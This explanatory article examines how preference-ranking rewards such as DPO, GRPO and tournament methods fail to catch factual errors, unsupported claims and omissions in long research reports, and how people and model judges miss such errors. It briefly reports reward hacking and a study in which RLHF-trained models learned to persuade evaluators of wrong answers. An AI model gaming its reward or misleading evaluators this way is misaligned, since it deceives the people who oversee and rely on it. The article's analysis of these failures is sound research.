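# What preference rankings miss in long answers: factual errors, missing evidence, and adding fact-checking to the reward

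## What is a relative preference reward, and what can go wrong with the facts in a long answer?

A relative preference reward is a training signal for a language model whose value depends only on how one answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. Developers use it when nobody can write down the right answer in advance. This is usually the case for the long, sourced reports produced by "deep research" systems, which search the web over many steps and then write up what they found. Because the reward only ranks these reports against each other, the highest-ranked one may still be false.

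### From choices to scores

Relative preference rewards come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer and receives a number called the reward for it, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Many tasks have no formula for the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as a method for problems that are hard to specify. People often cannot state what makes a reply good, but they can choose between two replies.

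In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Such pairs train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number for a whole answer. Today a model judge (a language model prompted to score or compare answers) often chooses between answers instead of a person.

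The step from choices to numbers goes through the Bradley-Terry formula. Give each answer a score $r$. Then the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

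The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer leaves the predicted choices unchanged. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions produce the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't rank a set of answers full of errors below a set of sound answers to a different prompt, because people's choices within each set could follow the same pattern.

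Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method which that paper introduced, drops the separate reward model. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability under a fixed reference copy, normally the same model before this stage of training. DPO uses $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ as the score, where $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and puts it straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

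$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the update is larger when the current scores rank the pair in the wrong order. This method is simpler than training a reward model first, but the label still applies to the whole answer.

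DPO in this form works from a stored set of pairs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works from fresh answers. For each prompt it samples a group of rollouts (a rollout is one complete answer from the model in training), 64 of them in the original mathematics experiments. Each rollout $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and from the rewards comes an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training makes that rollout more or less likely:

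$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

GRPO was attractive mainly because it needs less compute and memory than PPO, the older algorithm. PPO trains a second network of similar size to estimate what reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout receives the same advantage.

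The formula discards the absolute level and spread of the rewards. Four reports with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and four reports with rewards of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 get the same advantages. So GRPO makes every reward relative in its last step, whatever the reward meant before. The term "relative preference reward" refers to how $r_i$ itself was produced, before this step.

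### Where the number comes from

The easiest case is a reward that checks the model's answer against a known correct one. DeepSeek-AI trained the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) partly on mathematics problems, where a rule compares the final answer with the correct one, and on programming problems, where a compiler and a set of test cases check the code. The accuracy reward for one rollout does not depend on the other rollouts. If all sixteen rollouts in a group are wrong, they all get the same accuracy reward, and none gains an advantage from it. If a judge has to pick a winner instead, training still reinforces the least bad of the sixteen answers.

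For general questions, DeepSeek-AI had no such check and used preferences instead. It used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair of answers four times in random order, kept only pairs with a clear gap, and trained a reward model on the 66,000 that remained. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

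The other alternative is a pointwise score, which a model judge gives to each answer on its own, often using a rubric (a list of criteria or required points written for that prompt). Its weakness is that it separates answers of similar quality poorly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *ArenaRL* that scores bunch together as the model improves, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. In one example group from training, repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers. GRPO then divides by the small spread within the group, which makes judging noise look like a real difference in quality. One example query is weak evidence of how common this problem is, but the division has this effect wherever scores bunch together.

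Comparing answers side by side avoids this problem. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses what can be called a tournament reward. A model judge compares rollouts in rounds, winners advance and collect points, and the points become the reward.

An answer key would avoid this problem, but research reports are hard to grade with one. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) give two reasons: requests for long answers rarely specify everything a good response should contain, and judging a response often takes extensive, current information from outside the model. The same request can also have more than one good answer. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the example of a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One report models total demand under three scenarios and examines how sensitive the forecast is to its assumptions. Another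 divides older people into groups with different needs and looks for business opportunities in each. Both address the task, but a rule that compares a final answer with a stored one could not grade either.

A judge can still have good reasons to prefer one of the two reports, but as Wu and colleagues point out, a preference alone does not show that either report meets the essential requirements. Many sentences in a report are plainly right or wrong, even though the report as a whole has no answer key.

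### Four faults

It helps to take a report apart into claims, a claim being a single checkable statement. Imagine that a town council asks for a report on switching its street lamps to LEDs. The system reads a dozen documents, among them an audit from a neighbouring town that has already switched. (The towns and the figures are invented.) The facts in the report can then go wrong in at least four ways:

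1. A claim is false. The report gives 2019 as the year in which the neighbouring town finished the work. It finished in 2022, as the audit records.
2. A claim may be true, but no source that the system consulted supports it. The report asserts that residents sleep better under the new lamps. Perhaps they do, but none of the dozen documents mentions sleep.
3. A claim lacks the citation it needs. The report puts the fall in the town's lighting bill at 48%. The figure is correct and the audit contains it, but the sentence cites nothing, so a councillor who wants to check it has to repeat the search.
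4. The report leaves out important evidence. It recommends the switch and never mentions that, according to the same audit, one in five of the new lamps failed within three years. Every sentence in such a report could be true and properly cited.

People often call both of the first two "hallucinations". *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) separates them by labeling each checkable sentence in a research report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. The evidence contradicts the completion date, but it neither supports nor contradicts the sentence about sleep. The date therefore needs correcting, while the sentence about sleep needs another search, or a hedge, or deletion if the search finds nothing.

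A claim can also be supported without being true. "Supported" means only that the evidence consulted bears the claim out, and that evidence can be bad. Huang and colleagues warn that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. If the audit had the wrong year, a report that repeated it would contain a supported but false claim.

An unsupported number can be a real value reported as something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traces numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of the 53 unsupported claims in its hand-labelled samples, 47 contained a value that was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The other six had no source in the available files. The samples over-represent claims that had passed a check, and after correcting for that, the paper estimates the share of misplaced values at 81%. A claim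 with a misplaced value may well be false, but a checker that only searches the files for the number would pass it.

Citations also need checking, because a citation may not support its claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audits 4,649 citations that three models gave in answers to biomedical research questions, all pointing to records that exist. A model judge found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partially supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second model judge put the wrong-paper share at 10.6%. These figures are rough, because both judges read only titles and abstracts and would have missed support found only in the body of a paper. Even so, counting citations is clearly a poor substitute for reading them. Huang and colleagues note that checking only cited claims skips every claim without a citation, and that these are often claims a system has pieced together from several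 documents.

A checker can point to the sentence that has a wrong date, an unsupported assertion or a missing citation, even if judging that sentence requires outside documents. The fourth fault, omitting the failed lamps, leaves no sentence to point to. To notice it, a person or a program has to know what the report should contain, either from a list written beforehand or from a separate search.

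Such lists take work. Wu and colleagues had people review and fix 1,099 criteria in advance for the 40 tasks in their benchmark. Of these, 669, or about 17 per task, concern whether a report fulfils the request, covers what it must and respects the constraints. Having a language model write the list from memory takes less work, but Shao and colleagues caution that criteria written without a search risk missing evidence, so the list can omit the same evidence as the report.

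A reward that consists of points for winning does not record any of the four faults. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations of their May 2026 paper that tournament rewards "do not directly identify specific factual errors, missing evidence, or reasoning flaws". They call combining these rewards with finer-grained feedback or factuality verification a promising direction and leave it to future work. Their main results cannot show whether factual accuracy improved anyway, because the benchmark scores measure readability, instruction-following, comprehensiveness and insight, not the number of true claims.

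## What does a ranking tell the model about a particular error?

Training on rankings makes a model more likely to produce the answers that ranked higher. The reward applies to the whole answer, so when a winning report contains a wrong date, training makes that date more likely along with the rest of the report. Developers still have decent reasons to use rankings, which have raised benchmark scores considerably.

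### The case for ranking

A judge that scores reports one at a time has to rate each one without a reference point. Yang and colleagues argue that a 7 for one request may not mean the same quality as a 7 for another, and that the judge's standard may shift between stages of training. Under GRPO, drift between prompts does little damage by itself, because GRPO only compares rewards within one prompt's group. Drift within a group is worse, and it can happen because scoring eight answers separately takes eight calls to the judge, which may apply a slightly different standard in each.

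*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured how much rewards varied across repeated assignments in a multimodal reasoning experiment. For 500 prompts with eight rollouts each, it assigned rewards four times using separate scores and four times using a joint ranking of the rollouts that had passed a correctness check. The average variance of the reward across the four repeats was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with the ranking. That favours ranking, but steadier rewards only help if the gaps between good and bad answers did not shrink along with the noise, which the variance alone can't show.

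Pointwise scores can also saturate. A rubric mixes easy criteria with hard ones, and Yang and colleagues expect a model to learn the easy, stylistic ones first during training. Once every answer gets full marks for structure, that criterion no longer distinguishes between answers, even though harder skills such as using evidence may still be underdeveloped.

A ranking gives each answer a different reward. *RankBuffer* (2026), a paper on more efficient ranking rewards, plots the advantages within a group near the end of training. Those from pointwise scores often cluster, while those from ranks sit at distinct levels. But a ranking produces evenly spaced rewards regardless of how much the answers differ in quality. If eight reports are equally good and the judge must still order them, the top one gets the same reward as a report that is far better than the others in its group, so a forced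 ranking can also make noise look like a difference in quality.

### How Tournament-GRPO works

Before training starts, GPT-4o writes a rubric of five to seven items for each prompt. The items can concern completeness, depth, citation quality, fit with the instructions or clarity, and GPT-4o marks each as critical, important or nice to have. The rubric then stays fixed. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

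1. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tools for searching the web and opening pages, produces eight rollouts.
2. The program shuffles them and splits them into groups of two or four.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acts as judge. It receives the request, the rubric and the answers in one group, and picks one winner out of two or two winners out of four. Its instructions favour responses that are "accurate, complete, well-supported, and directly answer the query". It returns the winners' numbers and no explanation.
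4. Each winner gets a point and goes through to the next round. The tournament stops when one answer is left (with groups of two) or two are left (with groups of four).
5. The program runs the whole tournament $M$ times with fresh shuffles and adds up the points.

If $s_i$ is the total for rollout $i$, its tournament reward is

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

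where $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group. (A tiny number added below the line prevents division by zero.) This is min-max normalization: the best total becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0. An answer in the required format gets one more point, and the sum goes into GRPO.

A knockout tournament compares eight answers in pairs over seven matches. The winner gets three points, the losing finalist two, the two losing semi-finalists one each, and the other four none. Min-max normalization turns these points into rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 and four zeros. If all eight answers have the right format, the advantages are about 2.02, 1.07, 0.12, 0.12 and four times −0.83. The normalization hardly affects these advantages, since GRPO rescales the rewards anyway. It matters when some answers fail the format check, because it determines how much a tournament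 win counts relative to the format point.

One tournament is a rough measure. The second-best answer gets nothing if it meets the best in round one, and judging is noisy. Both are reasons to reshuffle and repeat. Yang and colleagues print a logged example with pairs and $M = 2$, in which the top answer in the group had three points in total. The champion of each tournament gets three points, so, assuming that all eight answers took part both times, each champion must have lost its first match in the other tournament. A judge with a consistent order of preference would have picked the same champion twice, for six points.

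The request in that example was for a research methodology on poor sanitation and livelihoods in South African low-cost housing. One losing answer had a garbled heading, "Queenship and Reliability". Yang and colleagues attribute its loss to weaker organisation and noisy phrasing, but this is their interpretation, because the judge gave no reasons. In training, the garbled heading and the sensible sentences in that answer all received the same reward.

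### What the tournaments achieved

Yang and colleagues tested their models on Deep Research Bench, a set of 100 research tasks from 22 fields. A model judge compares each report with a reference report. The untrained model scored 32.13. After the second epoch (pass through the training data), the best tournament setting scored 55.09. Comparing all pairs of answers and using each answer's win rate as the reward gave 50.57. GDPO, a pointwise method that normalizes the scores for each criterion separately before adding them, gave 50.71. The best tournament setting beat GDPO, the strongest baseline, by 4.38 points. The abstract gives a lead of 4.52, which is the lead over all-pairs comparison.

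Even the 4.38-point gain is probably an overestimate, because 55.09 is the best score among ten tournament settings, each trained only once. The ten average 51.81, about one point above GDPO, and four of them fall below it. The order of the settings also changed a lot during training. The setting that finished highest (groups of four, $M = 8$) had the lowest score after the first epoch, at 41.17. The setting that was highest at that point (pairs, $M = 3$) dropped from 52.28 to 47.81 in the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that different tournaments suit different stages of training. Random variation between runs could produce a similar pattern, and we can't distinguish the two explanations without repeated runs.

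In the main tables, the judge that supplied the rewards also did the final scoring, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's preferences. Yang and colleagues checked this by having another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, rescore models from the end of the first epoch. The four tournament settings they rescored got between 38.64 and 43.06, compared with 35.50 for all-pairs comparison and 33.53 for GDPO. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't come only from learning one judge's preferences. However, the setting that had led under the original judge came third of the four, and neither judge scored factual accuracy.

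Zhang and colleagues had published a tournament reward, ArenaRL, four months earlier. Their judge reads two rollouts, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scores each one, then repeats this with the order swapped because model judges tend to favour one position. The team tested five tournament formats with groups of eight rollouts on Open-Travel, their own travel-planning benchmark. Playing all 28 possible matches gave an average win rate of 32.9% against reference answers, compared with 32.5% for a seeded knockout with 14 matches.

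For the seeding, the model writes one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, and the judge compares each of the others with it. The resulting order sets the bracket, with the top seed meeting the bottom seed, so that strong answers don't eliminate each other early. The final order becomes a reward:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and the best answer has rank 0.

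With groups of 16, ArenaRL reached a 41.8% win rate on Open-Travel, against 16.4% for GRPO with pointwise scores. On Open-DeepResearch, the team's benchmark for research tasks, it reached 64.3% against 25.2%. The second gap is hard to interpret because win rates there count only valid final answers, and the GRPO model produced a valid answer in 17% of cases, against 99% for ArenaRL. The pointwise judge also received only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge received the work behind them, so the experiment changed both the scoring method and the information given to the judge.

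Open-DeepResearch has a criterion for accuracy, which covers factual correctness and internal consistency. ArenaRL won 55.6% of the comparisons on it, against 23.5% for GRPO. This is encouraging, but it was ArenaRL's lowest win rate on any of the seven criteria. The win rate also reflects the preferences of two model judges, one of which, Qwen3-Max, had supplied the training rewards, and it doesn't measure the share of claims that are true.

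ArenaRL also outscored pointwise GRPO on Deep Research Bench, by 37.6 to 28.6, when Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested both in *ArenaFlow* with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the evaluator.

Two later papers, *RankBuffer* and *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ran both tournament methods under common conditions. Each used Qwen3-8B as the model in training and four benchmarks for general requests and writing. Three of the *MatrixReward* authors had also worked on Tournament-GRPO. The table shows average scores from each study, which can be compared only within a column because the two studies used different benchmarks and judges.

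| Reward | Yang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | *RankBuffer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pointwise baseline | 50.71 | 56.09 | 53.44 |
| All pairs | 50.57 | 61.49 | 56.38 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 55.09 (best of ten) | 57.82 | 56.82 |
| ArenaRL | not tested | 58.62 | 57.47 |

Comparing the rollouts with each other beat pointwise scoring in both later studies. The tournament's advantage over all-pairs comparison shrank to less than half a point in one study, and in the other the tournament scored almost four points lower. In Shen and colleagues' results, nearly all of Tournament-GRPO's lead over the best pointwise method comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Tournament-GRPO scored slightly lower than that method on two of the other three benchmarks.

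Comparing answers doesn't guarantee a better score either. In *RankBuffer*, a method that compares each rollout with fixed outside answers scored 51.61, below the best pointwise baseline. In both papers, the model that gave the rewards also did the final scoring.

So ranking probably produces better-liked answers than pointwise scoring, and the choice of tournament format matters less than the first paper suggested. Neither conclusion is much evidence that the answers are factually accurate. *RankBuffer* itself recommends separate factuality and citation checks where errors could cause serious harm.

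### How much an order can carry

Eight answers can be ranked in $8! = 40{,}320$ different orders. Identifying one of those orders takes $\log_2 40{,}320 \approx 15.3$ bits, where a bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when both outcomes are equally likely. A knockout tournament among the eight provides at most 7 bits, because it has seven matches with two possible outcomes each. Repeated tournaments reveal more of the order, but if the judge has a stable order of preference, no number of matches can provide more than 15.3 bits.

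Suppose each of the eight answers makes 30 claims. Marking every claim as true or false takes 240 labels, which hold up to 240 bits of information, about 16 times as much as the full ranking.

That comparison somewhat overstates the information in the labels, which carry less when errors are rare. If one claim in ten is false, and errors occur independently, 240 labels carry about 113 bits. They carry as little information as the ranking only when fewer than two of the 240 claims are false. If the answers repeat each other's claims, there are also fewer separate facts to check.

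However, the ranking's 15.3 bits can't all be about facts, because the same order also has to reflect structure, relevance, depth and clarity. A report that finishes third gets the same reward whether it contains a false claim or a dull introduction.

Pointwise scores don't solve this, because a 6 out of 10 doesn't show where a wrong date is any better than a third-place rank does. Comparing answers criterion by criterion helps a little. Shen and colleagues have their judge pick a winner for each item in the rubric, which gives every answer a separate win rate on, say, its use of sources. Rankings on five criteria could carry up to 76 bits. But a low win rate on sources doesn't show which source is the problem, and the method merges the win rates into a single reward before training.

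### Four reports with the same wrong date

In an invented example, a clinic asks for a report on a new migraine drug, and the model in training writes four reports with ten claims each. The regulator approved the drug in 2019, but all four reports give 2021.

Report A is the best written. It also states that 73% of patients are still taking the drug after a year, a figure that the model made up. Report B leaves out the main clinical trial. Report C includes the trial and reads less well than A. Report D spends half its length on the history of migraine. The judge likes the writing in A, does not notice the invented figure, and ranks the reports A, C, B, D. ArenaRL's formula and GRPO then give these numbers:

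| Report | Main features | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best written, invented statistic | 1 | 1.34 |
| C | Includes the main trial | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| B | Omits the main trial | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | Partly off topic | 0 | −1.34 |

Every token in a report gets that report's advantage. Training therefore reinforces the invented 73% as strongly as anything in the group, and three times as strongly as C's accurate account of the trial. It also makes the true claims in B and D less likely.

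The wrong date appears in all four reports, so it gets all four advantages, and they sum to zero. More generally, let $f_i$ be 1 if report $i$ contains a certain sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The net push on that sentence is

$$\sum_i f_i A_i = \frac{N \cdot \text{Cov}(f, r)}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

where $\text{Cov}(f, r)$ is the covariance between containing the sentence and receiving a high reward. A sentence gains if the reports that contain it do better than those that don't, for whatever reason. The date appears everywhere, so its covariance with the reward is zero.

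This calculation assumes that an update affects the sentence in the same way in every report. In practice, the surrounding text and the length of the report differ. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a version of GRPO whose training objective averages over the tokens in each answer, so a sentence counts for less in a longer answer. The updates may therefore leave the date slightly more or less likely, for reasons unrelated to its being wrong.

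A better judge would improve the order of the reports, but the ranking would still give each report only one number. Suppose the judge had noticed the invented figure and put A third, behind C and B. A's advantage would have dropped to −0.45, and training would have discouraged A's eight sound claims and good writing along with the figure. If the judge had moved A down only to second, training would still have reinforced the figure.

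### Why a shared error cancels

The wrong date raises a further problem, which affects even a perfect fact-checker. Suppose that a verifier, a system that checks an answer's claims against evidence, finds the date in all four reports and that the training program subtracts a penalty from each reward. Write $\bar r$ for the mean reward, $s$ for the standard deviation, and $c$ for any constant added to every reward in the group. The new mean is $\bar r + c$. Each reward is as far from the mean as before, so the standard deviation is still $s$. The new advantage is

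$$A_i' = \frac{(r_i + c) - (\bar r + c)}{s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s} = A_i$$

A penalty of 0.5 is the case $c = -0.5$. The rewards change from 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 to 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5, but the advantages are still the ones in the table. The penalty therefore has no effect on training, even though the verifier was right about every report.

Replacing the judge with the verifier does not rescue the date either. Let the reward be factual precision, the share of a report's claims that the evidence supports. Report A scores 0.8, because two of its ten claims are wrong, and the others score 0.9. The advantages are about −1.73 for A and 0.58 for each of the others. The verifier has now turned training against the invented statistic, which is a real improvement on the ranking. But the date loses 1.73 in report A and gains 0.58 three times elsewhere, and again the total is zero. (Report B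 also does as well as C, since precision doesn't register a missing trial.)

The cancellation depends on every rollout getting the date wrong. If one report gave 2019, a verifier would score it higher, all else being equal, and training would favour the correct date. If the model writes the correct date 10% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct date. If it does so 1% of the time, about 92% contain none. Increasing the group size to 64 lowers that 92% to about 53%. This kind of training therefore corrects the model's most consistent errors most slowly.

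Group normalization removes whatever all the rollouts have in common, whether the rewards come from rankings, pointwise scores or verifier scores. Relative judging also discards the absolute quality of the answers before GRPO receives any reward. If A had contained three invented statistics and the judge had still put it first, every number in the table would be the same, but A's score from a verifier would have been lower.

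The two limits are separate, so removing one leaves the other in place. A verifier score retains the number of errors, but GRPO still subtracts the part of the score that all the rollouts share. Without that subtraction, the model would still learn nothing about the date from a ranking, because the ranking assigns the same four rewards whether the shared date is right or wrong.

Dropping the subtraction would not help much with verifier scores either. If all four reports received a negative reward for the date, training would make all four less likely, including their true claims. The model would still not learn the correct year, because none of the four reports contains it. Penalizing only the tokens of the date, after the normalization, would avoid the cancellation, but it requires feedback on individual claims.

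### Can enough comparisons make up for it?

One ranking carries little information about any particular error, but training uses thousands of rankings. If reports with invented statistics lose slightly more often than otherwise similar reports, the pattern should emerge over many prompts. A reward model trained on enough pairs could then learn to give lower scores to answers that contain errors. The covariance formula supports this. In a single group, the invented 73% was reinforced because it happened to be in the best-written report. Across many groups, such accidents should average out, leaving the overall tendency of invented figures to raise or lower a report's score.

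Detecting the effect of one kind of error can take many comparisons. Suppose that an invented statistic lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Between two otherwise equal answers, the judge picks the one without the invented statistic about 55% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 55% from 50% takes roughly 800 such comparisons (at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Real answers also differ in many other ways, which raises the number. Preference datasets are often big enough for this, at least for common kinds of error.

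Averaging helps, however, only if judges prefer the more accurate answer when other things are equal. An exact percentage can make a report look better researched, even if it is invented. If judges are fooled by invented percentages more often than they catch them, additional comparisons train the reward model to score invented statistics higher, and with more confidence.

The reward model must also detect errors that did not appear in its training data. From text alone, it might learn to give precise figures a lower score when they have no source, but it can't learn from other prompts that a particular drug was approved in 2019. It must have already learned that fact or have access to the documents. Training on many comparisons can therefore teach a general habit, such as leaving out unsourced figures, much more easily than it can correct a single fact.

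Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL don't train such a reward model. They use each set of judgments for one update and then, as *RankBuffer* points out, discard them, so the averaging has to happen in the model being trained. That model may eventually learn the same habits, but until then it also learns from chance features of each group.

A different reply is that comparisons can be precise if the pairs are. Take report A and make a copy, A′, that differs only in leaving out the invented statistic. If A′ wins, there is only one thing that the win can be about. DPO makes good use of such a pair. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each given the text before it:

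$$\log \pi(y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two such sums, with a matching difference for the reference copy. Before A and A′ diverge, their tokens and preceding text are identical, so their terms cancel exactly. After the edit, the words are the same again but follow slightly different text, so the terms cancel only roughly. Most of the remaining difference comes from the statistic. The cancellation that protected the shared date is useful here because it protects the eight sound claims.

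Ordinary sampling almost never produces two answers that differ in only one claim. Two rollouts for the same research request usually differ in their sources, their structure and most of their sentences. Someone has to build the pair by choosing a claim to change, and then know, or have a judge decide, which version is better. To correct a wrong date, they would also need the right one. A person or verifier that can do this has already found the error, and the comparison only passes the finding on to the model. If they didn't know which claim was wrong, they would have to try the claims one by one. With eight answers of 30 claims each, that takes 240 edited copies and 240 comparisons for a single prompt, while a knockout tournament among the eight answers takes seven comparisons.

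## Do people and model judges notice factual errors when they compare long answers?

Comparisons can teach a model to be accurate only if the judges notice errors. People miss many factual errors, especially in confident prose, and model judges miss many too. Some model judges score highly in tests on research reports, but those tests mostly measure other qualities, so the scores are weak evidence that the judges catch false claims.

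### What people notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, estimated how much each kind of error lowers people's ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of which came from four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether the text contained each of ten kinds of error. These included refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual errors and inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting information in the request. A regression then estimated the cost of each error:

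$$\text{predicted rating} = b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

Here $b$ is the expected rating of a text without errors, $e_k$ is 1 if the second group marked error $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the number of points error $k$ takes off the rating. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

A small weight on factual errors could mean that the raters missed them, or that they saw them and didn't mind much. It could also come partly from noise in the error marks, because random mistakes in the marks pull the estimated weight towards zero. Crowdworkers who marked the same text agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

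Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, got zero weight. This doesn't show that people tolerate them, because each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, and the method, Lasso regression, penalises large weights and shrinks those of rare errors the most. In the standard form of Lasso, with the team's penalty of 0.01, an error found in 1% of texts gets no weight unless it lowers the score by about a full point.

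The crowdworkers' error marks also depended on their general impression of a text. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant, but their statements were as likely to be true as those in the model's other texts, and the instructions asked crowdworkers to judge truth in absolute terms. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, perhaps because they decided that the text was bad and then assumed that it contained errors.

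A second experiment tested the effect of confident writing. The team instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, and checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the team did, and the gap was wider for assertive texts than for cautious ones. The team found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers found more. The team's marks aren't a perfect standard, since the people making them knew what the experiment was testing, but those people took more care over each text than the crowdworkers did.

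Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. People may reward assertiveness, or good answers may come across as assertive. If people do reward it, preference training should make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, did write more assertively than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but one model is only weak evidence about the effect of the training method.

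*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward for question answering and programming learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this reward did not improve the models' explanations, so evaluators found them unconvincing and often answered "unsure". Human approval therefore depended heavily on how well a model argued for its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

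More recent studies have used specialists and given them more information. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) asked annotators with relevant training to compare paragraph-length answers, mainly for factuality and completeness. The annotators had a reference answer that experts had reviewed, and each comparison took about seven minutes. When three people with doctorates repeated the task, they matched the original labels 79.9% of the time, with "tie" as a third option. This is far better than guessing, but at seven minutes each, comparing all 28 pairs among eight rollouts would take more than three hours for one prompt.

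Specialists often disagree about which research report is better. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), three PhD-level annotators independently ranked reports using prepared rubrics. Their agreement was 63% at first and rose to about 85% after they discussed their differences. The team dropped the cases on which the annotators still disagreed. A single reader's preference between two reports is therefore a noisy signal, even without considering whether the facts are right.

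### Planting errors in long answers

A direct way to test a judge is to plant an error and see whether the judge prefers the version without it. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, did this as follows:

1. They picked 100 requests at random from their benchmark, leaving out mathematical reasoning.
2. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers to each request at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.
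3. GPT-4o wrote a false statement to fit a particular place in the answer, and the team inserted it into one copy.
4. The team inserted a similar but true statement at the same place in the other copy.
5. The judge passed if it preferred the copy with the true statement.

Without the true statement in step 4, a judge could pass by penalising any sentence that interrupts the text. The team ran the same test with harmful phrases in place of false statements. Together, the two tests contain 7,200 pairs.

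The number of insertions grew with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. This could mean that an 8,000-token answer contains eight errors, but the total suggests that each pair contains only one. With 100 requests and two kinds of error, a separate pair for every insertion gives

$$100 \times 2 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) = 7{,}200$$

If each answer contained only one false statement, the judge had to find it in a text that could be eight times as long. If the longer answers contained several errors, the judge had more chances to find one, so any drop in accuracy with length is more worrying.

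The team tested two judges, both from 2024. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as answers grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than near the beginning or end. Length had less effect on the other judge, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, but that model was better at catching errors near the end. Huang, He and colleagues think it may have learned to focus on later text because both answers in a training pair follow the same prompt, so the differences come only after it.

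The test covered only two older models, so newer judges may not have these weaknesses. But the test was easier than real judging. The two copies differed only by one kind of insertion, whereas two real reports differ in nearly every sentence. GPT-4o had also written the false statements itself, so it may well have known they were false.

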